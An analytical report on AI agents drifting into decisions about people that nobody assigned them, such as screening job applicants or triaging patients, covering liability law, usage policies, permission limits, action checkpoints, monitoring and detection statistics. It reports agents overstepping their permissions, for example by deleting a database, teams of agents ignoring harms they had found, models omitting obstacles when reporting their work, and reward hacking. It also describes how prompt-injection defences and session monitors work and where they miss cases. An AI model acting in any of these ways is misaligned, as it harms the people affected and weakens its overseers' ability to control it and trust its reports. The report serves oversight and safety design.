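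A clinic patient who has a heart attack because she waited too long is covered if she can prove her case, but a patient who only waited an extra week isn't. The ignored applicant isn't covered either, even if the assistant ignored her because she was a woman. If she became clinically depressed, she could point to the words on psychological harm, but she would have to show that an email tool was unsafe and that being ignored caused her illness. The banned customer has no claim for his refund or his account. He could sue a kettle's manufacturer if a fault in the kettle had burned his kitchen, but that claim would be unrelated to the support agent.

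### Dates and the missing directive

The directive applies to products that reach the market or go into service from 9 December 2026. An agent released before then stays under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive originally said "after 9 December", so neither directive would have covered a product launched on that day. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected this to "after 8 December".

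Member states also had to pass their own laws by 9 December. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that five days before the deadline, Austria's government hadn't yet put a bill to parliament. A directive doesn't by itself impose duties on private companies, so until Austria passes its law, a patient there would have to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

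The EU had planned a second law for claims based on fault. The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2024), an updated version of a 2022 proposal, would have adapted national liability rules to AI, mainly by making evidence and causation easier to establish in some cases. It could have helped with losses that the product directive leaves out, though only where national law already recognised them. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for a new attempt. But *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that centrist parties in the European Parliament are divided over the idea.

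### Who would pay

Some scholars would require neither fault nor defect for liability. David Vladeck, for instance, has argued that strict liability may be the only stable answer for highly autonomous machines. The last column of the table covers a hypothetical law that makes deployers pay for any legally recognised damage their agents cause.

| Affected person | Fault | Defect | Strict liability for deployers |
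|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored applicant | Probably nobody | Nobody | The manager's firm, if the law recognised a lost chance of work |
| Banned customer | Probably nobody for the ban | Nobody | The retailer, if the law recognised the loss |
| Patient who only waited | Probably nobody | Nobody | Probably nobody |
| Injured patient | The clinic, the provider or both, if careless | The provider, and the model developer if its model was defective | The clinic |

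Stricter liability alone does little for the first three people, because the kind of loss they suffered is what makes their claims difficult. For the injured patient, strict liability would remove the dispute about what the clinic should have foreseen, but a small clinic would then pay for a fault in software it couldn't inspect.

If several companies are liable to her, the law has to divide the damages among them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that she lives in the United States and her damages are $200,000 for treatment and lost wages and $100,000 for pain and suffering. A jury assigns 50 per cent of the fault to the provider, 30 per cent to the clinic and 20 per cent to the model developer, and then the provider goes bankrupt.

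Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full $300,000 from the clinic or the model developer, and whichever pays must then try to recover the provider's share. Under purely several liability, each pays only its own share, so she gets $150,000. In fault cases, California applies joint liability to economic losses and several liability to the rest, so she would get all $200,000 of her economic losses and half of the other $100,000, or $250,000 in total.

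The EU directive makes manufacturers jointly and severally liable. The model developer counts as the manufacturer of a component, but it isn't liable if the defect comes from how the provider designed the agent. The clinic normally isn't a manufacturer, so the patient would have to sue it under national fault law, unless it had built or substantially modified the agent. If the clinic was careless too, the provider still owes her the full amount. A court can reduce compensation when the injured person was at fault, so the provider might argue that she played down her symptoms, but describing a symptom modestly on a booking form is hardly a fault. The companies can agree on who will bear the cost, but they can't use that agreement to pay her less.

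## Scope: limiting in advance what an agent may decide

The ignored applicant wouldn't need a legal claim if the inbox assistant had been unable to bury her message. An agent's scope is the set of actions and decisions that people allow it. Written scope is set by contracts, policies and instructions, while enforced scope is whatever the accounts, tools and software around the model let the agent do. The two can differ a lot. PocketOS's written rules forbade what its coding agent did to the database, but the access token allowed it. In cases of drift, the written rules often don't mention the decision because nobody thought of it, and the technical limits allow it.

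### The model developers' policies

Model developers set the outermost written limits, in usage policies that their customers must accept. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". Those areas include employment, credit and medicine. The previous version, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), covered only high-stakes "decisions". The new one adds transactions, submissions and "other steps" that materially affect a person's interests. This wording covers drift better, since a manager who would never call filing an email a decision might accept that it's a step. It's less clear whether leaving an email unanswered counts as a step.

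Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more specific. When a customer uses Claude for a high-risk recommendation, a qualified person with authority to change it must "meaningfully review" it before anyone acts on it. The customer must also tell the affected person that AI was involved. The list of high-risk areas includes "screening, ranking, advancing, or rejecting candidates" and "setting triage or waitlist priority", so it covers the clinic's calendar agent more clearly than the EU's AI Act does, but it doesn't cover banning a man from a kettle shop.

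The current version of Anthropic's usage policy took effect on 12 November. Anthropic explains in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) that it added examples because Claude had taken on "longer, more independent work" over the past year. In 2025 Anthropic applied its high-risk rules only to consumer-facing outputs, so they probably would not have covered an assistant that sorts a manager's mail.

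Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans automated decisions made without human supervision in high-risk domains if they have "a material detrimental impact on individual rights". An applicant usually has no right to a reply, so the manager's firm could argue that the ban doesn't cover leaving one unanswered. Human supervision also may not require a person to review each case.

These policies are contracts between a developer and its customers. Anthropic's policy binds everyone from the firm that builds a product on Claude to the person who uses it, and makes them responsible for what their agents do through tools. Once the inbox assistant starts screening, the software firm and the manager's firm may therefore both be in breach, though neither chose to screen anybody. The developer can warn them or cut off their access, but this does little for the applicant, who generally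 can't enforce a contract between other people.

A firm that plans to sell screening software can read the policy and build in a review step. But the manager whose assistant drifts into screening didn't plan for it, and so has no particular reason to look up the rule. The software firm can copy the ban into its own terms, which may help its position under the AI Act, but this won't change how the assistant sorts mail.

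### The deployer's instructions

The manager can also write limits into the agent's instructions, and the wording matters. The instruction "Don't reject job applicants" may achieve nothing, because the agent never writes a rejection. "Leave any message from someone looking for work in the main inbox" is better because it names something the agent does with messages.

Even a good instruction is only text for the model to process. Models usually follow instructions, but not always, as the PocketOS deletion showed. The more basic limit, according to Riedl and Desai, is that in any complex setting it's impractical, and perhaps impossible, to list every constraint in advance.

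The manager would also have had to think of job applicants in January, before there was a vacancy. The software firm is better placed to write this instruction, and it can include it in every copy of the product.

### Limits outside the model

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, which holds that every program and user should work with the smallest set of permissions the job requires. An agent might, for instance, have permission to read a calendar but not to delete it. Nannini and colleagues treat placing these limits outside the model as a challenge specific to agents. If the account's permissions set the limit, the agent can't exceed it by misreading an instruction.

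Google will soon limit what agents can do in a very large number of inboxes. From 1 February 2027, agents must reach Gmail, Calendar and Google's other office products through its own servers, which use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, according to *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* (Smith, 2026). Through the Gmail server, an agent can search mail, read it, draft replies and apply labels, but it can't send anything unless its maker has special partner access. Google also requires a person to confirm before an agent sends mail or changes who can see a file, according to *GmailやDriveを操作するAIは「専用の入り口」経由が必須に、Googleがメール送信や共有変更に人の確認を挟む仕組みを一般提供* (GameBusiness.jp, 2026).

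Under Google's limits, the inbox assistant couldn't send a rejection by itself, but it could still label two hundred applications "low priority" and draft warm replies to the forty it favoured. The applicants' trouble came from this sorting, while the limits apply to sending, which recipients at least notice.

Permissions can also expire. A service normally gives an agent a credential, a string of characters that proves it has permission, and can make that credential stop working after an hour or when the task ends. This suits a task with an end, such as moving one database, but an inbox assistant's work is ongoing, so its credential needs regular renewal. Renewal may be useful if it makes the manager review what the assistant can do now that her address is in a job advertisement. If renewing takes only one click, she'll probably do it without reviewing anything.

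*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) adds a record of who granted what. The design extends the protocols behind "sign in with" buttons and uses three digitally signed documents:

- One identifies the user.
- One identifies the agent and describes it.
- One, the delegation token, states that this user has authorised this agent, for which purposes and until when.

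A service that receives a request from the agent checks the signatures and the stated limits before acting. At the Australian gym, Andrew could delegate control over only his own bookings, so a booking system that checked his delegation would have refused to cancel a stranger's place.

The paper presents a design and doesn't test how much harm it prevents. A delegation record would also be useful after the fact, because it could show that the manager had authorised the assistant to manage email and had never mentioned hiring. But the record wouldn't settle whether managing email includes burying applications. Separate accounts also help after the fact, because they let a reader tell an agent's messages from a colleague's. Hale (2026) reports in *Google reveals Gemini Agents* that Google's new work agents get their own Gmail accounts.

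### Checking each action against a rule

Developers can also put a checkpoint between the model and its tools. Before each tool call runs, a separate program checks it against a list of rules, including details such as the recipient and the text. The program then allows the call, blocks it or passes it to a person. The model receives the result and can try something else. Because the program isn't a language model, the agent can't persuade it.

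*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) provides a language for writing such rules. For example, a policy might allow payments only to accounts the user named, and it can change as the task proceeds. People can write policies by hand or have a language model draft them from the user's request. The researchers tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the material the agent reads. In the first version of the paper, the attacks' success rate fell from 41.2 per cent to 2.2 per cent, and a later version reported zero. The agents remained about as useful.

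That result is excellent against hijacking, but it doesn't carry over to drift. A hijacked agent typically makes a call the user's task doesn't need, such as a payment to a stranger, so a rule can exclude it. The inbox assistant makes the same call when it files an application as when it files a newsletter, so a rule excluding that call would also stop it from filing newsletters.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) divides each rule into a trigger, a condition to check and a response, which may be to stop, do something else or ask the user. Its rules prevented over 90 per cent of unsafe actions by agents that run code and all hazardous actions in simulated household tasks, and checking took only milliseconds. Writing good rules was harder than enforcing them. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for the household tasks, about 96 per cent of what they flagged was hazardous, but they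 missed 29 per cent of the hazards. A rule protects only against what its author thought of, so forgetting something, as the manager did in January, is a problem here too.

For the inbox assistant, a rule in this style could look like this:

```
MAY_BE_APPLICANT(message) is true if the message
    has a CV attached, or
    mentions a vacancy or the sender's work experience, or
    is too unclear to tell

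BEFORE the agent sends, labels, files, archives or deletes:
    if MAY_BE_APPLICANT(message):
        hold the action
        keep the message in the main inbox
        show the manager the message, then the proposed action

EVERY DAY at 16:00:
    for each message more than 24 hours old:
        if MAY_BE_APPLICANT(message)
        and the manager has not opened it:
            add it to "Applicants waiting", oldest first
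```

The daily check is meant to catch omissions. A checkpoint runs only when the agent tries to do something, so it misses any message the agent never handles. The "oldest first" rule also matters, because an agent that chose the order of the waiting list could continue screening by putting some entries ahead of others.

### The same permission, different decisions

Almost all the difficulty in applying that rule is in evaluating MAY_BE_APPLICANT. The checkpoint can detect that the agent is trying to send an email, but the agent uses the same permission to book a meeting and to reject an applicant. Even the same sentence, such as "Thank you, we'll keep your details on file", may be a courtesy to a supplier and a rejection to a job applicant.

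How much this matters depends on the agent's tools. The retailer's support agent closed accounts with a button that has no other use, so the retailer can stop the agent from closing accounts on its own by removing the button or requiring a clerk to press it. The clinic's agent used its one tool for offering slots both to fill gaps and to do triage, so removing it would stop both. Limits on tools work when each tool corresponds to one kind of decision, but general agents sell partly because a few broad tools cover many kinds.

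One response is to restrict what the agent can read. The calendar agent needs the length of each appointment and how long each patient has waited, but not the reason for the visit. Without that field it can't rank patients by their wording, whatever its goal, and the clinic can see that the field is unnecessary without foreseeing that the agent might triage patients. This is probably the best single fix for any of the three examples. However, an agent that can't see "chest tightness" can't alert a nurse to it, so someone else has to read the forms. The restriction also wouldn't work for the inbox assistant, which has to read messages to answer them.

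Another response is to have a second model check each proposed action, in context, for certain effects, such as a change to somebody's chance of a job. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a related classifier, which flags actions that go beyond what the user authorised its coding agent to do. It wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions and missed nine (17 per cent) of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. That sample is too small to give a precise rate, and effects on people may well be harder to recognise than a deleted file.

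Suppose, with invented figures, that the manager receives 2,000 messages while the job is open, 200 of them from applicants. A classifier that recognises 95 per cent of the applications holds 190 and misses ten. If it also flags 2 per cent of the other 1,800 messages, she gets 36 false alarms, which is tolerable. The ten missed applications are more worrying because they'll tend to come from people who didn't attach a CV or whose English is unusual. A good classifier could therefore still leave the firm with a discrimination problem, though a smaller one.

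A classifier that looks at one action at a time also can't recognise triage. Offering Tuesday's slot to one patient is harmless. The clinic's problem appears only when someone compares many offers afterwards, as part of monitoring.

Developers could instead train the model to stop and ask when a task turns into a decision about a person. This is attractive because the model has processed the applications, and developers don't have to anticipate them in a rule. Riedl and Desai think alignment training, which adjusts a model towards helpful and harmless behaviour, makes models better at filling in what a user left unsaid. But they note that it has concentrated on overt harms such as instructions for bombs, and that the right action can change with circumstances. Their example is a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43. Buying eggs at the best available price is sensible in normal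 conditions, but not when a shortage makes even that price absurdly high.

Archiving mail from strangers is likewise sensible until the firm advertises a job. A model that recognised such changes every time would be better than any rule in this section, but nobody can promise that, and a model that asks too often is told to stop, as Luna was. For now, training models to recognise these changes is a useful supplement to limits that work even when the model misses one.

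### How carefully people review

Nearly all these limits eventually pass the decision to a person. The evidence on how people review decisions is not encouraging, but the usage policies are written on the assumption that a person's involvement makes the decision safe. OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT Agent users allow automated decisions on jobs or credit only with "human involvement", and Anthropic requires a meaningful review.

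Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 93 per cent of its requests for permission, according to *Claude Code auto mode*. Most of those requests were probably fine, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) gives stronger evidence. In this hiring experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 CVs with AI recommendations of differing quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on the CVs, and judged them less accurately, than those with the worse one. So people may scrutinise an assistant less because it is usually right.

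*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how biased AI recommendations affected 528 people choosing job candidates. With no AI or an unbiased one, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, in up to 90 per cent of cases. The recommendations were simulated and no real jobs were at stake, so recruiters who have to work with the people they pick may take more care. The manager may not, because she isn't a recruiter and has other work to do.

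The approval step can be designed to encourage careful review. The pseudo-code shows the manager the message before the proposed action, so that she forms a view before she learns what the agent would do. The software firm could also plant an obviously good application among those marked for filing and see whether she notices. Asking for fewer approvals also helps. A clerk who must approve every refund will soon approve them all without reading them, but one who sees only account closures, perhaps three a week, has time to read each case.

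Approval also changes who can answer for the outcome, because the decision is no longer unassigned once the manager has seen an application and agreed to file it. Holding her responsible is fair if she had the time and information to disagree. If she had only ten seconds, approval mainly provides someone to blame, which is another example of the moral crumple zone.

### When every agent keeps to its own task

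Suppose the software firm replaces the inbox assistant with several agents, each with a smaller scope, so that one labels messages, another drafts replies and a third archives. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that this is safer.

They gave the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of nine, consisting of a project manager and eight programmers that all ran on the same model. In one task, the agents built software that reads hospital records and decides whom to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and to cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. These goals conflicted by design. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so catching 27 of them cost at least

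(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient.

The agents had to either give up some money or miss some sepsis cases, and teams missed more cases than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 with two less capable models. On another task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points, so a stronger model doesn't always mean a larger gap.

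Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who each expect someone else to help. Agents in teams tested the finished software less often, so they found fewer failures. When they did find one, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. Across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team, but the gap fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the system, found harm and tried to fix it.

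Diffusion is therefore a plausible but unproven main cause on this task. The language model that labelled these behaviours from the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have biased its labels even though it had to quote evidence. The link was also much weaker on the news task, and all the models came from Anthropic.

Some obvious remedies didn't work reliably, including a group chat, having agents review each other's code, and telling programmers to report safety concerns to the project manager. It worked better to name one programmer as safety lead, responsible for making sure the whole system met the safety goal and able to change any file to do so. On the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by 26 points compared with an ordinary team. A safety specification written by the project manager added 15 points by itself, apparently by making the agents more cautious,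 and the two together added 32. The combination was the most reliable remedy on both software tasks, though it only partly closed the gap with Opus 4.6 on the news task.

The researchers had asked for triage software, so none of this was drift, but it shows a drawback of limiting an agent's scope, which is the obvious way to prevent drift. The agents that let patients through were, in a sense, respecting their scope. Srinivasan and colleagues accept that this is often sensible, because an agent that takes the initiative outside its task can do harm too. In the divided inbox, the drafting agent might process a list showing that 160 applicants will get no reply, and carry on drafting replies to the other forty because the rest aren't part of its task.

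A safety lead for the inbox would need the job of checking what happens to everyone who writes in. Giving it power to overrule the other agents, as in the experiment, would be risky because it could then make its own unassigned decisions about who gets a reply. Letting it halt the filing and refer the matter to the manager would be safer. This goes further than the reporting rule that failed in the experiment, because the lead has to look for problems and can stop the work. Nobody seems to have tested this version. Because the lead is software, a person at the firm would still need to answer to the applicant.

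### What the limits cost

Each limit makes a general agent less useful. The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* reports that Google's new rules provoked a backlash from business customers and developers, who complained that the rules could complicate building agents on Gmail. An assistant that can't send email is much less useful to the many people who have no job applications in their inboxes. Strict limits can also backfire if users respond by giving the agent their own passwords.

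These limits add very different amounts of work. Removing the support agent's "close account" button gives a clerk at the retailer a few more minutes of work each week. Hiding the reason for a visit adds almost no work for the clinic if a nurse already reads the forms. The inbox rule adds the most, because at two minutes each, the 190 held applications take the manager more than six hours. She would have spent about that long on them without the assistant, so she loses only the time it was saving her by screening people without her knowledge.

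It makes more sense for the software firm to leave the rule on by default, because otherwise she would have to remember to switch it on whenever her firm is hiring. In a month without a vacancy, at the same invented error rate, the rule would hold about 40 of 2,000 messages unnecessarily, and at ten seconds each they would take her about seven minutes.

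## Detection: finding decisions that nobody assigned

A rule that holds job applications for the manager will miss some that don't look like applications, and a limit on single actions can't detect that a calendar agent has begun to rank patients. Someone has to find these decisions after the agent has made them, usually without a complaint to point to them.

### What a detector has to recognise

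A detector could be anything from a manager who looks through a folder on Fridays to an AI model that processes every log. Whatever form it takes, it has to establish four things:

- The agent did something, or left something undone.
- This made a difference to a particular person.
- The difference concerned that person's access to work, credit, services, care or something similar.
- Nobody had asked the agent to make such decisions or designated it to.

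The last condition is the hardest to check because a log has no entry showing that nobody asked for something. The detector needs a list of the agent's assignments to compare with its actions. Nannini and colleagues hold that a provider's first task is to list everything its agent does to the outside world, what data it handles, which systems it connects to and whom it affects. They propose the list for legal compliance, but it would work equally well for detection. If the clinic's entry read "offers free slots to patients, longest wait first", an offer that skipped the longest-waiting patient would clearly not match it.

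The list will have gaps. For example, the retailer's manager may have agreed by phone that the agent could close accounts, and nobody wrote it down. The detector will then flag a decision that somebody did assign. This false alarm is fairly useful because clearing it takes a minute and leaves a record of who made the assignment.

### Three signals

The easiest signal to collect is a log of which data the agent reads and which tools it uses. If the calendar agent starts opening the "reason for visit" field before every offer, a reviewer can spot the change without reading what any patient wrote. The retailer would see use of the "close account" tool rise from zero in January to forty in March. This signal is almost useless for the inbox assistant, because it opens and files messages all day whether or not it is making decisions nobody assigned to it.

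A classifier over whole sessions can do better there. A session is one continuous run of an agent, and the classifier is usually another language model that reads the full record and estimates whether it contains an unassigned decision. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company moved to this method for a model that works alone for long periods because each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to an outcome that nobody would have approved. OpenAI's monitor follows the session as it develops and can pause it and alert the user, who may let it continue. When the company replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged everything they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long sessions,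 which is one way an assistant could lose track of a limit the manager set in January.

Reviewing sessions after they end is simpler. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes an OpenAI system that does this for its own staff's coding agents, looking for behaviour that doesn't fit the user's intent and sending suspicious cases to people. Reviewing afterwards would be soon enough for a decision about a job application, which can wait a day, but not for one about chest tightness.

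Session classifiers can miss both triage and silence. The calendar agent may handle each cancelled appointment in a separate session, and none of those sessions looks like triage. If the inbox assistant never touches a message, there is no action to classify.

Outcome statistics can reveal both. Suppose the clinic's receptionists used to offer 80 per cent of free slots to whoever had waited longest, and under the agent that share falls to 30 per cent. The clinic can tell that the agent must be using some other criterion, even without knowing which one. For the inbox, the manager's firm could count how many messages from strangers go unopened for a week, before and after it advertises a job.

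Finding the criterion takes more data. Suppose patients who use alarming words make up 20 per cent of the waiting list but get five of the ten first offers in one week. If the words made no difference and the offers were independent, these patients would still get five or more offers about one week in thirty. The clinic could reasonably ignore one such week, and a provider checking 300 clinics would expect about ten of them to show this result in any given week by luck alone. But if the pattern continues for ten weeks, and these patients get 50 of 100 offers, luck is no longer a plausible explanation. The provider could reach the same conclusion in a single week by pooling data from ten clinics.

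Even a clear pattern shows only that the agent is sorting people, not that nobody told it to. A nurse may have told it to put urgent cases first. In that case the clinic has assigned the decision and should instead ask whether the agent makes it well.

### Who can see each signal

Model developers can observe many agents, but only a small part of what each one does. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) explains that the company cannot reliably link separate requests from customers' software into sessions, so it analysed single tool calls for those customers. Anthropic also can't see whether a person later reviews the result. It can follow whole sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, because it is that agent's provider as well as the model's developer.

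| | Model developer | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data read and tools used | Single calls | Yes, across customers, if it keeps logs | Its own, if the provider shows them |
| Whole sessions | Only in its own products | Yes, if its contracts allow | Its own |
| Outcomes for people | Hardly ever | Only those that stay in its software | Yes |
| What people assigned | Only what is in the text sent to the model | Written instructions | Also what people said aloud |

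The software firm could notice that its assistant treats applications oddly in hundreds of inboxes, but only the customers know whether anyone wanted that. The clinic may learn which patients fell ill while waiting, but the provider usually won't. A sensible division of work would have the provider look for patterns and ask each customer a short, specific question, such as "Did you ask the agent to put patients in order of urgency?"

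### Why most alarms may be false

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose a provider's customers run a million sessions, of which 1,000 contain an unassigned decision. The classifier catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It raises 950 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so the share of alarms that are right is

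950 / (950 + 9,990) ≈ 9 per cent.

Reviewers would need about 910 hours to check the alarms at five minutes each. By the second week, they would probably be dismissing alarms without much thought, much as tired users approve requests.

A simple first filter can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose the provider uses the access log to pick out 50,000 sessions in which the agent handled information about people in a sensitive area, and these include 900 of the 1,000 cases. The classifier then catches 855 of the 900 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 49,100 sessions, which is 491. About 64 per cent of the alarms are correct, and reviewing them all takes about 112 hours. However, the provider finds 855 cases instead of the 950 it would find without the filter.

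The calculation slightly overstates the filter's benefit because it assumes that the classifier is as accurate on sessions that pass the filter as on the rest. These sessions resemble real cases, so the classifier will probably mistake them for real cases more often. If it wrongly flags 5 per cent of them, only about 26 per cent of alarms are right, though that is still much better than 9 per cent.

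The 100 cases that the filter drops are also hard to find by sampling, because they are scattered among 950,000 sessions. A reviewer would need to read about 28,500 sessions at random for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. A better check is to plant known cases and count how many the filter drops.

*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the sequence of filters OpenAI uses for its internal agents: activation probes (small classifiers that run on a model's internal activity), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally people. A provider that rents its model from somebody else normally can't run such probes, but it can use its own access logs.

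Filters also save money. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent roughly $400,000 on AI to analyse about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million file fragments from one hacking incident. Office sessions are far shorter. If classifying each one cost ten cents, an illustrative figure, filtering a million sessions down to 50,000 would cut the classification cost from $100,000 to $5,000.

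OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which an AI model caught about 98 per cent of reward hacking, where an agent games the measure of its success. But the auditors raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so about 40 per cent of alarms were right.

Nobody has measured how common unassigned decisions are, though their frequency matters more than most improvements to the classifier. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe misreporting of success in about 2 per cent of 8,600 real coding sessions. If unassigned decisions were that common, about 66 per cent of the alarms would be right even without a first filter.

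### What existing tests measure

*Boiling the Frog* comes closest to testing gradual drift. Bisconti and colleagues put each agent in a simulated office where it could list, read and write files. A simulated employee first asked for ordinary edits and later for something risky, such as removing the human sign-off from a software-release policy. The researchers judged the agent by comparing the files before and after, and ignored the agent's own account of its changes. The same method suits detection, because a mailbox shows which applicants got no answer, regardless of what the assistant reports.

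Across nine models and 1,403 scored requests, the agents left the files in the unsafe state 44.4 per cent of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, 20.5 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had a rate of 92.9 per cent. In scenarios drawn from the AI Act's high-risk areas, which include employment, the average was 46.5 per cent. The test didn't include the strongest current models. Each model tried each scenario only once, so the figures for individual models are rough.

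Risky requests that came after a few turns of harmless work succeeded more often than those in the first turn. This fits the idea that agents come to treat a series of edits as routine. But the early and late requests came from different scenarios, so their content may explain some of the difference.

Bisconti and colleagues also show how a low rate of unsafe actions can mislead. GPT-5.3 Codex's rate fell from 23.1 to 3.8 per cent when they ran it in different surrounding software, but the share of harmless tasks in which it made changes also fell, from 91.9 to 6.4 per cent. Similarly, an inbox assistant that answers nobody would pass any test that looked only for unequal replies.

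The results probably reflect obedience more than drift, because the simulated employee requested every unsafe step, even in the scenarios about "scope expansion", in which an agent's goals or actions spread beyond their original limits. The three invented agents acted without any such request.

To study real use, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' software made between late 2025 and early 2026, and had Claude classify them. About 80 per cent seemed to come from agents with at least one safeguard, 73 per cent seemed to have a person involved somehow, and only 0.8 per cent seemed irreversible. Anthropic warns that Claude tended to overestimate human involvement.

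Those numbers are much more reassuring about deleted databases than about buried applications. Moving a message to a low-priority folder is reversible, so it would presumably count among the other 99.2 per cent, although in practice nobody reverses it. Anthropic also grouped similar actions and scored them from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy. Agents that monitor email and alert people to urgent business messages scored 7.5 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. The manager's assistant does something similar, and the risk score may well be accurate for the messages it passes on. But it's hard to see how a score for single actions could include the risk to people whose messages the assistant left alone.

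The same study gives some evidence that people watch their agents. In Claude Code, new users let the agent run without approving each action in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and very experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic has since analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, so it is feasible to study whole sessions at that scale. Both datasets are about coding, where a programmer can run the result and see it fail. Some failures outside coding, such as an applicant giving up after waiting too long, produce no error message to alert a manager.

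OpenAI tests its models in simulated workplaces for improper actions, including unauthorised transactions, data loss and excessive access. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra produced unintended outcomes, such as sharing a dashboard too widely, 89 per cent less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is real progress on agents overstepping their permissions, but a clinic can't work out from a percentage reduction how often to expect trouble.

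The company's November results were less encouraging. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those of agents' work, but more often left out known obstacles when reporting what they had done. If an assistant can't open thirty CVs and reports only that the inbox is tidy, the manager has no reason to look for the applicants whose CVs weren't read.

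None of this work measures how often an agent with an ordinary goal ends up making decisions about people that nobody assigned to it, and no other published test appears to do so.

### A test that would measure drift

Researchers could build such a test around the inbox by giving the agent the goal "keep my inbox under control" and a simulated mailbox full of invoices and newsletters. Partway through, the firm would advertise a vacancy and 200 applications would arrive, but nobody would mention hiring to the agent.

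The applications would come in pairs that differ in one detail, such as a line about retail experience or a name that suggests the applicant is a woman. At the end, the researchers would check what happened to each application, including any the agent left unanswered. They would also check whether the agent ever raised the matter with the manager. If the detail changed the outcome and the agent never asked, the agent made an unassigned decision.

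Language models behave a little differently each time, so even identical applications may get different outcomes, and some pairs should therefore be exact copies. If outcomes differ in 6 per cent of the identical pairs and 15 per cent of the pairs that vary in experience, then experience accounts for roughly nine percentage points. The researchers should also run a version in which the manager does ask for the ten best applicants, to check that their scoring detects a decision when there is one.

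They would need many runs, because the true rate of drift could still be about 1 per cent even if none of 300 independent runs showed any. An invented mailbox may also leave out whatever causes drift in a real one. OpenAI avoids this problem for chat models by using real conversations. The Decoder reports that the company replayed about 1.3 million of them with new models to estimate how often particular problems would occur, and that it can compare the estimates with real data after release. A provider could replay real mailboxes in the same way, with simulated tools so that no applicant received a second reply. It would need its customers' agreement, and it would be using messages from applicants who had not agreed to this.

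### What to do after an alarm

The deployer should first stop the sorting, which the clinic can do without switching off the agent by making it offer slots strictly by waiting time while someone investigates. A pause that the user can override with one click, like the one in OpenAI's monitor, is also reasonable. But a manager who reads "this agent appears to be screening applicants" and presses "continue" has assigned the decision to the agent, which changes who is responsible for what follows.

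Next, the deployer should pause any outcome it can still change. The manager's firm would delay its job offer, and the retailer would suspend the closures and keep the customers' store credit intact. Both should preserve the logs, which software often deletes on a schedule.

A person then has to make the decisions again. She should work from the original applications, without the agent's labels, since recruiters tend to follow a recommendation once they have seen it. She should also reconsider every applicant, including the forty who got a warm reply, because they went through the same unassigned screening. Reconsidering only the people who complained would favour the persistent. A clinic can't wait for the logs to be studied first. That same day, a nurse should ring the patients whom the agent passed over.

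Telling people what happened matters even when the firm can no longer put it right. An American job applicant normally has 180 or 300 days, depending on the state, to file a discrimination charge with the EEOC, but she has no reason to file if she thinks the firm was merely rude. The notice should state what the agent did, over which dates, and whom to contact. It shouldn't include the agent's explanation of its reasons unless someone has checked it.

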